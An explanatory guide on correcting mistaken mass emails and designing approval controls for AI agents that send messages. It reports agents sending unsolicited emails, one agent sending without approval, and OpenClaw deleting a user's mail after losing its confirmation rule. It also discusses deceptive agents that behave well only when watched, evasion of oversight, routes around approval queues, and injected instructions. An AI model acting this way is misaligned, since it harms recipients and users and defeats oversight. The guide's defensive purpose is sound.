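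3. **Use the same channel, sender name and list.** Take the list as it stood when the original went out, because people may have joined or left since. Write to everyone on it, not only those whom the mailing service recorded as opening the original. Such records miss some readers, and others will open it later.

4. **Put the error in the subject line.** "Correction: the Leeds office is open on Monday 7 December, not closed" tells people what they need to know even if they never open the email. "Update" or "Apologies" does not.

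5. **State what is true in the first sentence.** Then mention the false claim once, so that readers know which message to ignore. Connor Desai and Reimers cite research showing that corrections work better when they repeat the misinformation explicitly. Add a sentence on how the mistake happened, if the cause is known, and tell people what to do if they have already acted on it. A longer apology can wait.

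6. **Add a second channel.** Choose one that reaches people who miss the first, such as a text message for students or a notice at the entrance for office staff. Correct the website too, because people who doubt the email will look there. If the error could cost someone money or put them in danger, phone those most at risk.

7. **Ask known forwarders to pass the correction on.** These may include managers who sent the original to their teams, owners of other mailing lists, and journalists who have asked about it. Give them a short text that makes sense to someone who has seen only a forwarded copy. For a public post, Silverman advises contacting the people who reposted the error and asking them to share the correction with their own followers.

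## Deciding what an AI agent may send without approval

An AI agent with access to a mailbox can make the same mistakes as a person, and it can repeat them for hours while its user does something else. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which messages it may send without approval.

### Unwanted email from AI Village and Instinct

In the AI Village experiment, the non-profit Sage gives AI agents their own Google accounts and open-ended goals. On 22 December 2025 Sage told ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. By Christmas Day they had sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, sent 24 on the first day, and another, running on Claude Opus, sent 11. These figures come from an AI-written summary, so they may not be exact.

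In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how one of the emails went out. The Opus agent found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the records of a public software project. It typed a message into Gmail, clicked Send and checked that the number of emails in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. That check could confirm that the email had gone out, but not whether Pike wanted it. Pike wrote on social media that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

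Other recipients complained directly to the agents. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, wrote only "Stop." Sage then told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and they complied. But they began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, and Sage soon had to rule those out as well.

Earlier that year, four of Sage's agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, and most contained errors or made-up claims. Many probably reached nobody, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, later said that Sage should probably have changed the agents' instructions then.

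In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that an AI assistant called Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), the email was innocuous, but Stanton disconnected the assistant from her email because she no longer trusted it. The company behind Instinct said it had made changes to prevent some actions. The incident shows that an agent can lose a user's trust by sending even a harmless message without approval, though one user's account doesn't show how often this happened to others.

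### What current agents can send

Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reports that until August 2026, Claude could help manage a Gmail inbox but could not send from it. Claude can now send, reply to and forward emails, and by default it asks first. In Auto mode it can act without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* warns that this check "can miss risky actions".

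OpenAI offers several permission levels for the apps that users connect to ChatGPT. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, making a purchase and deleting a file among the actions that may need additional review. Companies can also build "workspace agents" for repeated tasks. By default, these agents ask before sending, editing or posting anything, but the builder can change this to "Never ask" for some apps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. The builder can also restrict an agent to emailing addresses at one domain, such as the company's own.

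In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, personal assistants that keep working in the background. Built-in rules determine when a dot must ask for approval, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. When a dot does research nobody asked for, it has read-only tools and cannot send messages.

Companies have a commercial reason to make their agents ask for approval less often. Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) reports that Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, said people had criticized the cautious early settings because dots constantly asked for permission. OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December) that dots now ask less often for permission they already have, though they still check before important actions. It also plans to give dots their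 own email addresses.

Google's Gemini took the most cautious approach in June 2026, telling a reviewer that it could not send an email, according to TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*.

| Agent | Normal behavior | What people can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Gmail | Asks before every send | Auto mode can send without asking |
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Depends on the permission level | Some apps offer "Allow all actions" |
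| ChatGPT workspace agents | Ask before every send | The builder may be able to choose "Never ask" or limit recipients |
| Dots | Built-in rules decide when to ask | Users can add rules |
| Gemini (June 2026) | Helps with drafts but does not send | Not applicable |

Approval settings mostly concern kinds of action, such as sending email, and not the number of recipients. Someone who turns off approval because an agent answers individual emails well may also have allowed it to email a thousand people.

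### What a clean record proves

Even a long run of successful broadcasts is weak evidence that an agent no longer needs approval. Suppose each broadcast independently has a chance p of containing a serious error. The chance of n broadcasts in a row without one is

(1 − p)^n

If an agent's rate of serious errors is higher than about 3/n, the chance that it makes none in n sends is below 5 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So after 300 sends without a serious error, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent. At that rate, one broadcast in 100 would contain a serious error that could reach everyone on the list.

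Whether 1 percent is low enough depends on what an error would cost. As with any hold, a review is worthwhile if p × G × L (the error rate, the share of errors caught and the loss) is greater than its cost C. Replacing p with 3/n gives the number of clean sends needed before the record alone justifies dropping the review:

n = 3 × G × L / C

For a review that costs $80 and catches 60 percent of errors, this gives:

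| Loss from a serious error | Clean sends needed | Time needed at one send a week |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 45 | 10 months |
| $20,000 | 450 | 9 years |
| $200,000 | 4,500 | 87 years |
| $2 million | 45,000 | 865 years |

This standard is cautious because it uses the highest error rate that fits the record. A common best guess for the rate is 1 / (n + 2) after n clean sends, or about 1 in 300 after 300. Even at that rate, reviewing a message that could cost $200,000 would save about $400 per send, five times the cost of the review.

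The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed the errors. If Sage had judged its agents' 300 emails to charities and journalists only by complaints, the record might have looked good, because people who never receive an email can't complain about it.

If a person approved every message, an agent's clean record is partly the reviewer's work. The agent may have sent 300 good emails only because the reviewer corrected 20 of the drafts. The organization should therefore record how many drafts the reviewer rejected or changed, and judge the agent by that number.

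An agent's good record on one task may not carry over to another. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, tested an agent called OpenClaw on a small inbox, and it worked well. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent had to condense its working notes to make room. In the process it lost her instruction to confirm before acting, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, and it began deleting her email. Likewise, 300 replies to individual emails show little about how an agent would handle a mailing to 50,000 people.

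A record of supervised sends is least informative about an agent that behaves well only while somebody is judging it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an agent is deceptive in this way and makes no errors under supervision. An ordinary agent with an error rate of 1 in 500 would complete 300 supervised sends without an error 55 percent of the time, while a deceptive one always would. A clean record would therefore raise the chance that the agent is deceptive from 1 percent to about 1.8 percent.

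In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it didn't consistently disclose its actions and could sometimes evade human oversight, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI unveils ‘Dots’ AI agents just a day after delaying model*. The Dots agents launched on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, but an organization should still take its records of what an agent sent from the mail system, not from the agent's own account. A deceptive agent may hide a fault from the reviewer, but requiring approval at least keeps the agent under supervision.

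### The case against approving every message

Most mass mail is routine, and a mistake in it does little harm. If a library's newsletter gives the wrong time for a book club, a few people may turn up early. According to the table, less than a year of clean weekly issues can be enough to justify relaxing approval for messages like this.

People make these mistakes too. An executive assistant sent Amazon's premature layoff invitation, and an official emailed the Afghan resettlement spreadsheet. An agent that compares every address with the intended list may well be more reliable than a tired employee. That is a good reason to require approval for people's riskiest broadcasts as well, but a weaker reason to exempt agents, because many organizations may use the same model, and a fault in it could cause errors at all of them in the same week.

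Constant requests for approval can also make people careless, as with the nurses whose double-checks became automatic, so asking less often can be safer if the system picks the right messages for review. Suppose a manager who receives 100 requests a week catches only 10 percent of the errors, but would catch 60 percent if there were only five requests. If those five messages account for 90 percent of the possible loss, reviewing only them would prevent 54 percent of the loss, compared with 10 percent for reviewing everything.

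Delay can also do harm, especially with warnings. An agent that detects a failed water pump at 3 a.m. may be able to alert residents hours before a manager wakes up.

Willison gives a different reason for requiring approval. He thinks a person should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time, so even an agent that wrote flawless thank-you letters would need permission to send them.

An organization can meet most of these objections by giving some approvals in advance. For example, a person can approve a newsletter template, the list of people who signed up for it, and the calendar that supplies its dates. That authorizes every issue without anyone having to read each one before it goes out. The residents' alert can work the same way, with approved wording that the agent may send only when a sensor confirms the fault.

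### A rule for approving broadcasts

The amount of approval should depend on both the audience and the content:

| Message | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Individual messages within a weekly limit on recipients | None, but the mail system keeps a log |
| Approved template, list and source of facts | One person, when setting it up |
| New text that would exceed the weekly limit | One person, for each message |
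| Sensitive content, such as jobs, prices, health or personal data | Two people, including one who knows the facts |
| Any new public statement | Two people, including one who knows the facts |

Sensitive content needs approval even when it goes to only one recipient. The email with the Afghan spreadsheet had a single recipient, so the system should check how many people's details a message contains as well as how many people will receive it.

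The weekly limit should apply to the number of different people an agent contacts, across all its messages. A limit of 20 recipients per message would not have stopped the kindness emails, because the agents sent them one at a time. A limit of 20 different people a week would have stopped the Haiku agent on the first day. The Opus agent sent 11 emails that day and 12 the next, so it would have reached the limit on the second day. A single limit shared by all agents working on the same goal would have stopped them all on the first day.

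A mailing list should count as all of its members, and the limit should cover texts, posts and calendar invitations as well as email. Twenty is only a starting point, since a customer service agent may need to answer hundreds of people a day. Replies can have a higher limit than messages to strangers, but they still need one, because an attacker can write to an agent first and include instructions that trick it into sending something. Testers of the AI assistant Instinct reported that it was easy to phish, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*.

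Permission to draft should be separate from permission to send. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling a dot to get its user's approval of the exact wording and recipients before sending any email, and not to treat that approval as covering later messages. These instructions are sensible, but OpenClaw lost a similar one, so it is safer to enforce them outside the agent. Claude's users can turn off individual tools, which should let them remove sending and keep drafting. For a stronger barrier, an organization can keep the password or access key for sending in a separate program that the agent cannot control.

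That program can run the approval process as follows:

1. The agent submits the text, attachments and recipient list to a queue.
2. The program counts the recipients and works out which level of approval the message needs. If it can't tell, it chooses the stricter one.
3. It calculates a hash of the whole submission and shows the approver the actual message, not the agent's summary of it.
4. The approver accepts or rejects that version. An approval expires after a set time, such as 24 hours, in case the facts change.
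5. Just before sending, the program calculates the hash again. If anything has changed since the approval, the message goes back to the approver.

Some companies already sell parts of such a system. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes rules that can limit an agent to an approved list of recipients. The mail service rejects messages to anyone else before they are sent. OneCLI offers organization-wide rules that can block an action, cap its use or require a person's approval. An individual agent's permissions cannot loosen those rules.

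The control for stopping a broadcast must also work without the agent's cooperation. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenClaw began deleting Yue's email, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. Any member of the team should be able to stop the queue from a phone, but only an approver should be able to restart it. The team can test the control with a harmless message.

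An agent that can use a web browser may be able to bypass the queue. Willison realized that even if Sage had disabled its agents' Google accounts, they could have signed up for free email elsewhere. The organization therefore has to block other email services on the agent's computer, as well as instruct the agent not to use them. If the agent has its own email address, as OpenAI plans for dots, messages from that address must go through the queue too.

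The approver must be a person, not the agent or another copy of it. A second AI system can usefully check thousands of addresses, but it may share the first one's false beliefs about the facts. The approval step also needs protection, because users can let a dot control their computer, where it might be able to click an "Approve" button meant for them. OpenAI addresses a similar risk in purchases by requiring a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, for each payment made through its Wallet feature, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). An organization could require the same check before releasing a broadcast.

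OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. Approved templates and limits on recipients would apply the same idea to messages.

### A routine newsletter

Suppose an agent prepares a museum's weekly newsletter for 8,000 subscribers, and a serious mistake would cost about $2,000. At first, an editor approves each issue. After 45 issues with no serious errors in the agent's drafts, the museum can approve the template, subscriber list and events calendar, then stop reviewing every issue. If the editor finds one serious error, the same 95 percent standard requires about 71 issues.

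The queue then releases an issue automatically only if it follows the template, links only to the museum's website, has no attachments and goes to about as many people as last week. If the list grows from 8,000 to 80,000, a person must approve the issue first. An editor must also review any article the agent has written from scratch, because nobody has approved its claims. The editor can still read one issue in ten, chosen at random, to check whether the quality has changed.

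If the museum switches to a new AI model, the old record becomes weaker evidence, so the editor should go back to approving every issue for a while. The same applies if the agent starts sending a different kind of message, such as appeals for donations.

### A price change for 50,000 customers

An energy company wants an agent to tell 50,000 customers their new prices. If a wrong notice costs $4 per customer to sort out, an error in every copy would cost $200,000. By the earlier calculation, the agent would need to write 4,500 notices without an error before the company could safely stop reviewing them. A company that changes its prices twice a year would take 2,250 years to send that many.

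The agent can write the notice and fill in each customer's price, but two people should approve it. Someone from billing checks the new prices and the date they take effect, and a second person checks the wording and the recipient list. Reading the template isn't enough, because the text can be correct while the prices belong to the wrong customers.

By the rule of three, if the reviewers read 300 randomly chosen notices and find no errors, up to about 1 percent of the notices could still be wrong, which is 500 customers. Software can compare all 50,000 prices with the billing system, but the agent should not write that software, because it might repeat the agent's mistake.

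The first approval should cover only a pilot group, and the rest of the mailing should need a second one. In between, the agent can sort the replies and point out possible faults. It can also have permission to stop the mailing, since a mistaken stop usually only delays it. The company should start early enough that a pause doesn't make the notice late.

### A public statement

A public post has no recipient list, so the system should treat it as exceeding any limit on recipients. If a software company wants to announce that a security flaw has exposed some customers' data, an agent can collect the facts and draft the announcement, but it should not have the passwords for the company's social media accounts or website. The head of security checks the facts, the person responsible for public statements approves the exact wording, and one of them publishes it.

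If the company's service fails at night, customers may need a notice before either of them is available. The company can approve a short statement in advance, such as "Our service is down. We will post an update within an hour." The program that holds the password can publish it when a separate monitoring system confirms the failure. The statement shouldn't give a cause, because nobody will have checked it yet. Publishing the statement commits the company to an update, so the program should also phone the person on duty.

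People will probably ask questions under the announcement, and anyone can read the answers. An agent that replies in the company's name is therefore making further public statements, even though it addresses each reply to one person. It can post answers the company has already approved, such as where to change a password, but it should pass a question like "Was my data stolen?" to staff.
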